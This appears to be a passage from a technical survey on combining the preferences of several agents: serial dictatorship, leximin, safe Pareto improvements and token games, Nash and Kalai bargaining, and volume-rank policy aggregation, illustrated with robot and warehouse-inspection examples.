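de las Heras Molins, Roy-Almonacid and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference*, avoid adding across agents. In their traffic simulations, each vehicle ranks its own objectives and responds to what the others do, until none can do better alone. No vehicle outranks another, but the result is an equilibrium, and as the prisoner's dilemma shows, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone.

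Many path-finding systems rank the agents. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) describes one such method, prioritized planning, in which the first robot plans its route as if it were alone and each later robot treats the earlier ones as moving obstacles. This is much faster than planning all the routes together, but the survey *Where Paths Collide* (2025) notes that a bad order can make the routes much less efficient overall or leave the last robots with no route.

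The priority order usually has nothing to do with whose task matters more. Scheffe, Kahle and Alrifaee (2025), in *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, report that most systems use rules of thumb or search for an order that works. *Route Fragmentation Based on Resource-centric Prioritisation for Efficient Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) considers ranking farm robots by name, route length or time spent on the current task. *Pivot-and-Station Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) compares five orders, including a random one, and none was best throughout. These are good ways to choose an order if the aim is to get every robot to its destination, but they do not justify giving one agent everything it wants when the agents' goals conflict.

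### Serial and random dictatorship

Economists call a lexicographic order of agents a serial dictatorship. *Arrovian juntas* proves a sharper version of Arrow's theorem, in which only rules of this type satisfy unanimity and independence when there are at least three outcomes. Under a stronger form of unanimity, there is exactly one rule for each order of the agents, so five robots have 120 possible rules. The agents' rewards give no reason to prefer one order to another.

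In house allocation, where each person receives one house, *Breaking Ties among Equals* (2024) shows that serial dictatorship wastes nothing and that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Both results hold even if the order depends on which houses earlier people took. Misreporting doesn't help because each person chooses from the houses that are left, and their own report cannot change which ones those are. A tolerance would remove this protection, since A could exaggerate its rewards to make the tolerance worth less.

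House allocation suits the rule because the first person is indifferent to who gets the other houses, which leaves later people with real choices. But each of the robots' joint policies fixes how both robots behave, so A's choice leaves B nothing to decide.

Choosing the priority order at random treats the agents equally without comparing their rewards. A fair coin toss between P1 and P5 gives each robot an expected return of 5, the same as P6, the only Pareto-dominated policy. P3 gives each robot 6, so the toss is not Pareto optimal even though P1 and P5 both are.

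Strict priority causes this loss, because randomizing works well when a tolerance is allowed. With a tolerance of one unit for whichever robot comes first, the toss is between P2 and P4, and that mix beats P3 on average.

### Why leximin requires a comparison

Leximin also considers agents in order, but the order depends on how well off they are rather than on a fixed priority. It maximizes the return of the worst-off agent, then uses the next worst-off to break ties, and so on. Like maximin, it selects P3 in the robot example and requires comparing levels across agents, such as judging that B is worse off than A under P2.

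If B earns two points per room, P2 returns (9,8) and P3 returns (6,12), so leximin selects P2 instead. This change does not affect serial dictatorship. It moved the plain sum's choice from P2 to P4, in B's favor, but it moves leximin's choice against B because the higher numbers make B look better off. At half a point per room, P3 returns (6,3) and P4 returns (3,4.5). Leximin selects P3 because the lower return is 3 in both and P3 has the larger higher return.

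Leximin requires comparing only agents' reward levels, so in theory it doesn't require comparing their gains and losses. But *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels can also compare differences. If so, a designer who knows enough to apply leximin also knows enough to add up the agents' rewards.

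## Safe Pareto improvements and bargaining from a default outcome

Leximin requires judging which agent is worse off, but comparing each outcome with a default requires only judgments about one agent at a time. The default is what happens if the agents reach no agreement, and an outcome is an improvement if it Pareto-dominates the default.

If P6 is the robots' default, only P3 is an improvement, because P2 gives B one room fewer than P6 and P4 gives A two parcels fewer. This default narrows the front from five policies to one. If P1 is the default, no policy is an improvement, since every other policy gives A fewer than ten parcels. A default of (0,0) rules out nothing. Randomizing adds options when P6 is the default, because mixes of P2 and P4 with expected returns from (5, 7.3) to (7.8, 5) are also improvements.

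All of this assumes that the agents know what the default is.

### When nobody agrees on the default

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can predict mutual defection, so both can see that agreeing to cooperate is an improvement. Chicken has no such obvious default. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can dare or swerve. Each does best by daring while the other swerves, but if both dare, they crash. One stable outcome favors the first driver and another favors the second. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes the problem of predicting which one will occur as "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

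*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes three ways that bargaining from a default outcome can fail to produce an agreement. The players may have no idea how they would play by default. They may disagree about it, as when each player in a game of Chicken expects the other to swerve. Or they may lie about what they expect, since a player who claims to expect a win can ask for more.

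*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way around the problem. In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a commission of experts decide whether to send an army. If both commissions send one, the war gives each country −3. The countries can agree in advance that the commissions may send only their leaders, and reward the commissions as if a clash between leaders were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before and should solve it in the same way, but a clash now gives each country 1.

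This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off, however they would have played the original. The change works only if each country can prove that its commission follows the artificial rewards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that this is hard when the people with a stake in the result make the decisions. They propose a token game instead, which needs only promises that an observer can check afterwards.

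### Chicken with Concede

The 2026 paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrates token games with a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third action, conceding. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | (−9,−9) | (5,1) | (8,0) |
| Player 1 swerves | (1,5) | (3,3) | (8,0) |

Player 2 gets more from swerving than from conceding, whatever player 1 does. Conceding is therefore strictly dominated, and the players can expect player 2 never to concede. But conceding leads to the outcome with the largest total reward, and an agreement can use it.

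In the token game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the players reveal their papers at the same time. The words have an effect only because the players have promised beforehand to turn each pair of words into particular actions and payments in the real game.

| Words on the papers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
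| Both "dare" | (−9,−9) | (−2,−2) | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| 1 "dare", 2 "swerve" | (5,1) | (5,3) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| 1 "swerve", 2 "dare" | (1,5) | (3,5) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both "swerve" | (3,3) | (4,4) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

The payoffs are correct. Conceding gives (8,0), and a payment of 3 turns this into (5,3). In the top row, the expected payoff is −9 × 5/12 + 3 × 7/12 = −2. Every token payoff equals half the original payoff plus 2.5, and no player does worse in any row.

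The agreement keeps a crash because, if the players promised each other (4,4) instead, writing "dare" would be better for each player whatever the other wrote. Both would write it and get 4, so a player who had expected to get 5 from the original game would refuse to sign. The token game keeps the crash proportionally as bad, so daring is as risky as before. When both players randomize in equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/6 in both games.

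### The assumptions

The guarantee relies on two assumptions:

- Players never use strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions doesn't change how they play. After one round of removals, other actions may become dominated, and the players remove those as well.
- Players play isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if their actions match up one to one and a positive affine transformation, a separate one for each player, turns the payoffs of one into those of the other.

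The second assumption means that behavior depends only on the information in the "cardinal, no comparison" row of Sen's classification. The guarantee can fail if players respond to anything else. For example, if neither driver will ever risk a payoff below −5, both swerve in the original game and get 3, but in the token game both might dare and get −2.

Neither assumption requires comparing the players with each other. A safe improvement does require comparing each player's own payoffs across games, such as judging that 3 in the token game is better for player 2 than 1 in the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer handle this by giving each player a single utility function over the outcomes of all the games.

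### Which games have a safe improvement

A simple safe improvement is a single agreement that is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that remains after the removals. Other safe improvements need a token game, which changes each player's payoff from *v* to *mv* + *b*, with *m* above zero. Whether one exists depends mostly on the fact that two points determine a line. Without payments, a remaining outcome that is already Pareto optimal in the whole game, including mixes of outcomes, must keep its payoffs. With payments, only a remaining outcome with the largest total payoff must keep them. If two outcomes with different payoffs must both stay the same in a two-player game, they fix two points on each player's line, so *mv* + *b* must equal *v* and nothing can improve.

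The table gives the resulting conditions for two players. "Remaining" outcomes are those left after the removals.

| What the players can promise | When a token game improves on the original |
|---|---|
| Mixes of the original outcomes | If no remaining outcome is Pareto optimal. If exactly one is, it depends on the other payoffs. |
| Mixes, and destroying some of one's own payoff | If no remaining outcome is Pareto optimal, or exactly one is and it is the best remaining outcome for a player whose payoffs vary |
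| Mixes and payments | If no remaining outcome has the largest total, or some player whose payoffs vary gets the same payoff, either their best or their worst, in every remaining outcome that has it |

In Chicken with Concede, the outcome (1,5) is Pareto optimal because no other outcome gives player 2 as much as 5. With mixes alone, no safe improvement exists. Player 1's payoffs cannot change, because the payoff of 1 at (1,5) is neither player 1's best nor worst. Only player 2's payoffs could rise, but no mix can raise player 2's payoff from a crash without changing player 1's, because a crash is the only outcome that gives player 1 −9.

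Destroying payoffs solves this. The players can replace the crash with a mix worth (−5,−5), after which player 1 destroys 4 units and ends at −9 as before. Player 2's payoffs can then rise from −9, 1 and 3 to about −5, 2.1 and 3.6, but player 1 gains nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in any two-player game where mixes alone provide no safe improvement, destroying payoffs can provide one for only one of the players. In this example, both players can gain only if they can pay each other.

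In other games, mixes of outcomes are enough. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each expects a payoff close to 5, and no single agreement gives both that much. A token game that changes each payoff from *v* to 0.6*v* + 2 leaves a payoff of 5 unchanged and raises every lower payoff. By this formula, a naval clash worth −10 becomes −4, which an even mix of clash and joint control provides. The paper lists −5.5 instead, apparently by mistake, since the two games would then not be isomorphic.

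Requiring safety can also rule out agreements that every player expects to gain from. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the players might end up at (4,0) or (0,4) but could agree on (3,3). If each lopsided outcome has a probability of one half, each player's expected payoff is 2, so both would expect to gain from the agreement. But both lopsided outcomes are Pareto optimal, so without payments any safe improvement must leave them unchanged. A safe improvement has to be acceptable whatever the players expect, and a player who expects to get 4 would lose by agreeing to 3.

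### Payments require a common unit

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer utility to each other without loss or limit. This sets an exchange rate, because player 2 gains exactly one unit for each unit player 1 gives up. Suppose player 2's programmer doubles all of that player's payoffs, and the players still trade one unit for one. The token outcome (3,5) becomes (3,10), which totals 13. The largest total in the original game is now 11, so the players can no longer deliver the promised payoffs. Rescaling doesn't affect token games that use only mixes or destroyed payoffs, because the available and promised payoffs change in the same proportion.

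If the robots' owners both accept money, one can pay the other, and the market sets the exchange rate, so no one has to judge whose gain matters more. But a clean room can't compensate a robot that cares only about parcels.

Players can also extend the method by paying outsiders. In the ordinary version of Chicken, without Concede, the total is 6 in every outcome except a crash, where it is −18. The players can promise an investor that whenever both write "dare", they will avoid the real crash, pay the investor 24, and divide the remaining loss so that each still ends at −9. They sell this promise before playing and share the price. If each dares with probability 1/6, the promise is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, and selling it at that price raises the players' expected total from 5.33 to 6. The investor is making a bet and can lose money.

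### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff independently from the range 0 to 1. The table shows how often each method provided a safe improvement across all the games, and how often it could benefit both players. The rows with artificial rewards cover the approach used for the desert commissions.

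| Method | A safe improvement exists | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with destroyed payoffs | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| Artificial rewards | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Artificial rewards with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |

Without payments, token games help in only 1.5% more of the games than a single fixed agreement does. With payments, the rate rises to 46.3%, but in 33% of all games only one player can gain. Assuming that players also rule out actions dominated by a random mix of other actions raises the rate with payments to 51.6%.

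These rates are for games with no structure, and they may be higher or lower in real disputes. They still suggest that comparison-free safe improvements are uncommon unless a game contains good outcomes that the players would not reach by themselves.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who have beliefs about each other and act on them. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. In the paper's example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

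Programs can still fail to coordinate here even if they read each other's code. If each owner believes that the other's program will probably give in to one that won't compromise, each submits a program that always chooses its owner's favorite slot, and they never meet.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. It works out what the two original programs would do against each other.
2. If the result is not Pareto optimal, each program announces a set of improvements it would accept. The set can depend on the other program.
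3. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that is Pareto optimal within it. Otherwise the original result stands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players who use such programs can guarantee themselves at least the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff each player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. This is 1 for each owner, so two stubborn programs would fall back on something at least as good as slot 3. Each player can safely offer this fallback because the other player gets no more from it than they would by giving in completely, and so has no reason to become more stubborn to get it.

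The guarantee can be computed without comparing the players' rewards, but it depends on which outcomes are available. On the robots' front, A's lowest return is 0, at P5, and B's is 0, at P1, so the guarantee is (0,0). If P1 and P5 were unavailable, it would be (3,4).

The proof assumes that players submit their programs at the same time, can read each other's code exactly, and are certain that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a later document by DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports that the published algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites the other side to bargain harder.

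### Choosing among improvements with the Nash solution

When several safe improvements exist, the players may disagree about which to adopt. In the random games, token games with payments led to a real conflict over this choice in 8.35% of all cases. If one player got their favorite improvement, the other received on average only 8.6% of the most they could have gained. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can accept whatever improvement the other side demands and often still benefit. This works if one player is accommodating, but if both insist on their favorite, the conflict remains.

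The players now have a bargaining problem with a clear default, which is to play the original game. John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. (Nash voting, a method for handling moral uncertainty, is a different idea.) Among the outcomes that give nobody less than the default, it maximizes the product of the gains:

∏ (*uᵢ* − *dᵢ*)

Here *uᵢ* is agent *i*'s return and *dᵢ* is its return at the default. In the random games, it gave each player an average of about 62% of their largest possible gain.

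Shifting or rescaling a reward does not change the choice. Adding a constant to B's reward raises B's return and B's default equally, so B's gain stays the same. Doubling B's reward doubles B's gain under every policy, so every product doubles and their order stays the same. The table applies the rule to the robots.

| Default | Product at P2 | Product at P3 | Product at P4 | Choice among the six | Choice with randomizing |
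|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 36 | 36 | 27 | P2 and P3 tie | (6.9, 5.8) |
| (1,1) | 24 | 25 | 16 | P3 | (6.8, 5.8) |
| (2,0) | 28 | 24 | 9 | P2 | (7.9, 4.9) |

The Nash solution can use strengths of preference, even though they are useless under the conditions of Sen's theorem. Stating how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another requires a third outcome for comparison, and the default always provides one.

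Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, rank learned policies by the product of the agents' returns, which is the Nash solution with a default of zero. They prove that a measure must rank policies this way if it satisfies Pareto optimality, equal treatment of agents, continuity, and the condition that the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio of each agent's returns under the two policies. The loss from learning to maximize the product, measured in the product itself, grows exponentially with the number of agents, partly because a product of many returns can be very large.

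Like relative utilitarianism, the product contains an exchange rate. Near any outcome, a 1% rise in A's gain offsets a 1% fall in B's. The default therefore determines how many rooms a parcel is worth, and someone has to choose or discover the default.

### Kalai's proportional solution

Ehud Kalai's 1977 proportional solution explicitly compares the agents' rewards by fixing a ratio between their gains over the default. It then picks the feasible outcome with the largest gains in that ratio. If the gains must be equal, the default is (0,0) and the robots can randomize, they get about 6.3 parcels and 6.3 rooms. If B's programmer awards two points per room instead of one, equal gains in points give 8.6 parcels and 4.3 rooms, while the Nash solution stays at 6.9 parcels and 5.8 rooms.

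This sensitivity is a fault only if the unit is arbitrary. If a parcel and a room matter equally, equal gains are a reasonable aim, and the Nash solution doesn't use that information. In 1975, Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a compromise in which each agent gets the same share of its largest possible gain. This also gives the robots about 6.3 parcels and 6.3 rooms, and the result doesn't change when B's points double, but it treats one agent's largest possible gain as equal to another's.

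### When the default is unjust

A default can result from force or luck, and improvements on it preserve the advantage one party gained that way. Suppose each robot could do one unit of work without an agreement, so that the default is (1,1) and the Nash solution selects P3. If A parks across the corridor and prevents B from cleaning, the default becomes (1,0). The Nash products are then 32 for P2 and 30 for P3, so the solution selects P2, and A gets nine parcels instead of six by harming B. DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which two countries replace a war over territory with a lottery that gives each country the same chance of winning as the war would. The lottery avoids the deaths, but the country with the stronger army still tends to get the land.

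One reply is that refusing the improvement wouldn't remove the injustice, since the weaker country would face the same odds and a war as well. DiGiovanni considers it an advantage that safe improvements preserve bargaining power, because higher demands could make conflict more likely and lower ones could make a party easier to exploit. Unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, safe improvements also don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. This is a strong argument when the parties would otherwise fight, but it shows only that the improvement is better than fighting. The gains may go entirely to the party that was already ahead. In one example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, player 1's best outcome is worth 6 and player 2's is worth 5, and a safe improvement with payments can raise only player 1's payoffs.

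A designer who controls both robots can also define the default by what each agent is entitled to instead of what would actually happen. Setting it at (1,1) even when A blocks the corridor removes A's incentive to block it. This requires a judgment about rights, but not about whether a parcel is worth more than a room. Independent parties may not accept such a default, because one that could do better by refusing the deal has no reason to sign.

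The prospect of an improvement can also make the default worse. If the parties know that an agreement will soften any conflict, they may demand more, much as insurance can encourage risk-taking. DiGiovanni considers two possible safeguards. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the agreement. The stricter one requires the demands the agent would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent meets only the weaker condition if, for example, it demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50% had it known in advance that no agreement would protect it. Whether agents need to meet the stricter condition is still an open question.

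## Policy Aggregation: replacing rewards with ranks

Bargaining solutions measure each agent's gain over a default outcome, which some groups don't have or can't agree on. Ranking policies doesn't require a default. If A prefers a policy to 70% of the alternatives, that figure stays the same no matter how many points A's programmer awards per parcel. Alamdari and colleagues use ranks to choose one policy for an AI system that serves several people with different reward functions.

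There are too many policies to rank by hand. A system with 243 situations and six actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ deterministic policies, and infinitely many policies if it can randomize. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure volumes instead of counting policies.

### The occupancy polytope

A policy's long-run behavior can be written as a list of numbers *d(s,a)*, the share of time it spends in situation *s* taking action *a*. These shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The system must also enter each situation as often as it leaves:

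Σₐ *d(s,a)* = Σ P(*s′,a′,s*) · *d(s′,a′)*

Here P(*s′,a′,s*) is the probability that action *a′* in situation *s′* leads to *s*, and the sum on the right runs over all situations and actions. Because these conditions are linear, the possible lists form the occupancy polytope, where a polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a triangle or a cube.

The designer turns a point of the polytope back into a policy by dividing *d(s,a)* by the total time spent in *s*, which gives the probability of choosing *a* in *s*. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that policies without memory can produce every point, so the designer can ignore policies with memory when only average returns matter.

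Suppose a robot moves between two rooms and at each step either stays or crosses. It must cross equally often in both directions, so its polytope is a triangle. The corners are always staying in room 1, always staying in room 2, and crossing at every step. An agent who wants the robot in room 1 gets returns of 1, 0 and 0.5 at these corners.

For example, a policy might keep the robot in room 1 for 75% of the time. The policies this agent likes better form a triangle at the first corner, reaching a quarter of the way along one side and half of the way along the other. This triangle has one-eighth of the total area, so the agent prefers the 75% policy to the other seven-eighths of policies, which gives it a rank of 87.5%.

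### Why rescaling does not change a rank

In general, agent *i*'s rank for a policy with return *v* is the share of the polytope's volume that gives the agent no more than *v*:

F*ᵢ*(*v*) = vol{*d* : J*ᵢ*(*d*) ≤ *v*} / vol(all *d*)

A positive affine transformation turns every return J into αJ + β. The policies that returned at most *v* are the same ones that now return at most α*v* + β, so the rank stays the same. The polytope doesn't change either, because it depends only on the environment's dynamics, not on rewards.

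These ranks contain more information than an ordinary preference list. If P2 delivered seven parcels instead of nine, it would still be A's second choice among the six joint policies, but A would rank many random mixes of policies differently. An agent's ranking of all the mixes determines its reward function up to a positive affine transformation, so volume ranks reflect how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another. Sen's impossibility result does not apply because each rank depends on the whole polytope, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

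### The proportional veto core

Hervé Moulin introduced the proportional veto core in 1981 to give every group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. A coalition blocks an option if the coalition's share of the voters plus the share of options that all its members prefer to it exceeds 1. The core contains every option that no coalition blocks.

Each robot is half of the group, so it can block any policy that it ranks below more than half of the six. A blocks P4 and P5, and B blocks P1 and P2. Together they block P6, because both prefer P3. Only P3 remains in the core, and this is still true if P6 is unavailable.

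For policies that may randomize, Alamdari and colleagues replace the share of options with a share of volume and add a small tolerance ε, so a coalition blocks a policy only if the two shares add up to at least 1 + ε. They use an algorithm from earlier work on federated learning, in which many parties train one model together. The *n* agents take turns, and each removes slightly less than 1/*n* of the polytope's original volume, starting with the policies it likes least. Some policies always remain, and all of them are in the core.

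Suppose the controller can choose among the six joint policies at random each day. As ε shrinks, the core approaches the stretch of the Pareto front from (5.5, 6.9) to (7.0, 5.7), so it still contains infinitely many mixes. The algorithm picks one end of this stretch, depending on which robot goes first. If A goes first, it removes the half of the mixes that give it fewer than about 5.5 parcels. B then removes nearly everything else and keeps its favorite, (5.5, 6.9). If B goes first, the result is (7.0, 5.7). The robot that goes last has an advantage, and nothing in the rewards determines which robot that should be. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) lists both serial veto rules and simultaneous ones, in which nobody goes last, for choosing from the core of a finite set of options.

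### Quantile fairness and the centroid

A policy is *q*-quantile fair if every agent's rank for it is at least *q*. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with *q* = 1/e, or about 37%, always exists, however many agents there are and however much they disagree. The proof has three steps:

1. Take the centroid of the polytope, its center of mass.
2. For each agent, the policies exactly as good as the centroid form a flat slice through it. Everything on one side is worse for that agent and everything on the other side is better.
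3. By an inequality that Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960, any flat cut through the centroid of a convex shape in *k* dimensions leaves at least (*k*/(*k* + 1))ᵏ of the volume on each side. This is never less than 1/e, so every agent prefers the centroid to at least 1/e of the policies or is indifferent.

No guarantee above 1/e is possible in general. Suppose ℓ agents face one situation with ℓ actions, and each agent dislikes a different action. Any policy must take some agent's disliked action at least 1/ℓ of the time. The policies that are no better for that agent make up at most ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1) of the volume, which approaches 1/e as ℓ grows. In the example printed in *Policy Aggregation*, each agent instead likes a different action. This seems to be a slip, because an equal mix would then give every agent a rank of at least 50%, rising toward 63% as ℓ grows.

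The centroid ignores the agents' rewards, so it is usually a poor choice. Alamdari and colleagues propose the max-quantile rule, which finds the largest *q* that some policy can achieve for every agent. For a given *q*, they calculate the return each agent needs and use linear programming to check whether any policy gives all the agents their required returns. They search for the largest *q* by binary search. With six policies to mix, the theorem guarantees each robot a rank of 40%, and the centroid gives each about 49%. The max-quantile rule gives each about 70%, with returns of (6.2, 6.3).

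Quantile fairness comes from research on dividing indivisible goods. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) compares what a person receives with a random bundle, and guarantees a rank of 1/(2e) if a version of the Erdős matching conjecture, an open problem in combinatorics, is true. Alamdari and colleagues pointed out that their own guarantee was twice as high and needed no conjecture. In *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (2026), Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran raised the guarantee for goods to 1/e, still assuming the conjecture.

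Jain and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on the conjecture, by making the random bundle smaller. With *n* people, each good is in the bundle with probability *c*/*n* instead of 1/*n*, and the guaranteed rank is e⁻ᶜ. Their proof works for *c* = 1/250, which gives a rank of 99.6%. This is higher than 37% because the rank is measured against smaller bundles, which contain on average only 1/250 of an equal share of the goods.

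### Approval voting and the Borda count

The Borda count gives each robot's favorite of the six fixed policies 5 points, its next choice 4, and so on down to 0. P3 gets 3 points from each robot and wins with 6, while P6 gets 4 and the others get 5 each. Both robots rank P3 above P6, so P3 gets a point from each robot for beating P6, while every other policy gets that point from only one robot. If P6 is removed, the robots rank the remaining five policies in exactly opposite orders, so all five tie at 4 points and the rule doesn't select a winner.

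Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, describe the same problem in training AI systems on human feedback. In their example, half of the people rank three responses ABC and the other half rank them CBA. Pooling the two groups' comparisons, which is common practice, makes the compromise B look no better than A or C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, fitting a single reward function to many people's pairwise choices ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Zhong and colleagues avoid the tie by learning a separate reward for each group, but they then combine the rewards by taking their sum, product or minimum, which brings back the need to choose units or a zero point.

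In the volume version, a policy's Borda score is the sum of its ranks across agents, Σ F*ᵢ*(J*ᵢ*). In approval voting with cutoff α, an agent approves a policy if its rank is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Setting α = 1 gives plurality, where an agent approves only its best policies.

| Rule | Difficulty of finding a winner |
|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | Efficient, given estimates of volume |
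| Max-quantile | Efficient, given estimates of volume |
| Approval, α up to 1/e | Efficient, because some policy has everyone's approval |
| Approval, α above 7/8 | NP-hard |
| Plurality | NP-hard even to approximate well |
| Borda count | Unknown; Alamdari and colleagues suspect NP-hard |

Efficient randomized methods can estimate the volumes. Plurality is hard to compute because satisfying one agent completely can rule out satisfying others. In the proof, agents are points in a network, and each link is a situation in which the two agents it joins want different actions. An agent gets its best return only if it wins at every one of its links, so no two completely satisfied agents can be linked. Finding the largest set of agents with no links between them is a well-known hard problem.

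The Borda count is hard to maximize because of the shape of F*ᵢ*. As an agent's return rises, its rank climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A sum of such curves can have many peaks. If every agent is past the steepest part of its curve, the sum has only one peak and standard methods find it. Alamdari and colleagues also give a slower method for the general case, and prove that any *q*-quantile fair policy has at least a fraction *q* of the highest possible Borda score.

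### Monitoring five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulation of warehouse inspections. Each of the five warehouses is normal, at risk or having an incident, which makes 243 possible situations. At each step, the system can inspect one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or do nothing. An uninspected warehouse moves one stage closer to an incident with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

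Every agent loses 1 unit of reward for each inspection and receives a penalty for incidents at the warehouses it cares about. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents. With five agents, one agent's penalties could be 20 times as large as another's just because of the choice of units. To estimate ranks, they sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a curve to each agent's returns.

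One scenario had five agents, each concerned with a different warehouse. The other had ten agents, each concerned with a random selection of warehouses. The table shows averages over ten simulated environments, with each agent's return rescaled to run from 0 at its worst policy to 1 at its best. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning all agents do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better.

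| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (largest sum) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (leximin) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian rule reached its large sum by almost ignoring one agent. The egalitarian rule, which is meant to protect the worst-off agent, also did badly. Because all the rewards are costs, an agent whose penalties have a large multiplier looks worse off than the others and gets more of the inspections. With ten agents, the max-quantile rule gave the most equal results, and Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare.

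These results show that arbitrary units can ruin a sum or a leximin rule, but they are weaker evidence for ranks. Both measures in the table use returns rescaled by range, which is itself a comparison between agents. If an incident really were 20 times as bad for one agent, giving that agent more inspections might be right, but it would still appear unfair in the table. The experiment also leaves out relative utilitarianism, which is equally unaffected by the random multipliers, so it cannot show whether ranks work better than rescaling.

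### Equal ranks as equal claims

The max-quantile rule raises the lowest rank among the agents as far as possible, so it treats a rank of 60% for A as worse than a rank of 70% for B. This is a level comparison, with ranks in place of rewards. The Borda count makes a unit comparison, since a gain of ten percentage points for A offsets a loss of ten for B. Both rules rely on the assumption that equal ranks give the agents equal claims, without measuring how much a parcel or a room matters.

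That assumption is hard to defend for an agent that barely cares which policy is chosen. If B cleaned between 9.99 and 10 rooms under every policy, its ranks would still run from 0 to 100%, and it would have as much influence as A. If B cleaned exactly 10 rooms under every policy, Alamdari and colleagues would leave it out of the calculation. A change in B's returns, however small, can therefore take it from no influence to full influence. Any rule that ignores scale and treats agents equally has this problem, because multiplying B's reward by a large number makes a trivial preference look strong.

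Returns are also used to break ties. The approval rules often leave many tied policies, and the max-quantile rule sometimes does. To avoid choosing a dominated policy, Alamdari and colleagues select the tied policy with the largest sum of rescaled returns, the quantity that relative utilitarianism maximizes. In approval voting, this tie-break matters more as the cutoff falls, because at a cutoff near zero every agent approves almost every policy and the sum determines which one is chosen.

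### Duplicating an action

Describing A's actions differently can change a volume rank, although rescaling A's reward cannot. Suppose the controller can use only P1 and P5, and uses P1 on a share *s* of the days. A's rank for this mix is *s* and B's is 1 − *s*, so the max-quantile rule chooses *s* = 1/2, which gives (5,5).

Now suppose an engineer lists P1 twice, perhaps because the robot can carry parcels on its left or right side. Each agent gets the same return from either version. The polytope changes from a line to a triangle, with one corner for each version of P1 and one for P5. The mixes that use P1, in either version, for less than a share *s* of the days form a smaller triangle at the P5 corner. Its sides are *s* times as long, so it has *s*² of the area. A's rank is now *s*² and B's is 1 − *s*². They are equal when *s* is about 0.71, so the rule gives 7.1 parcels and 2.9 rooms.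 With *k* copies of P1, A's rank is *sᵏ*, and ten copies would give A 9.3 parcels.

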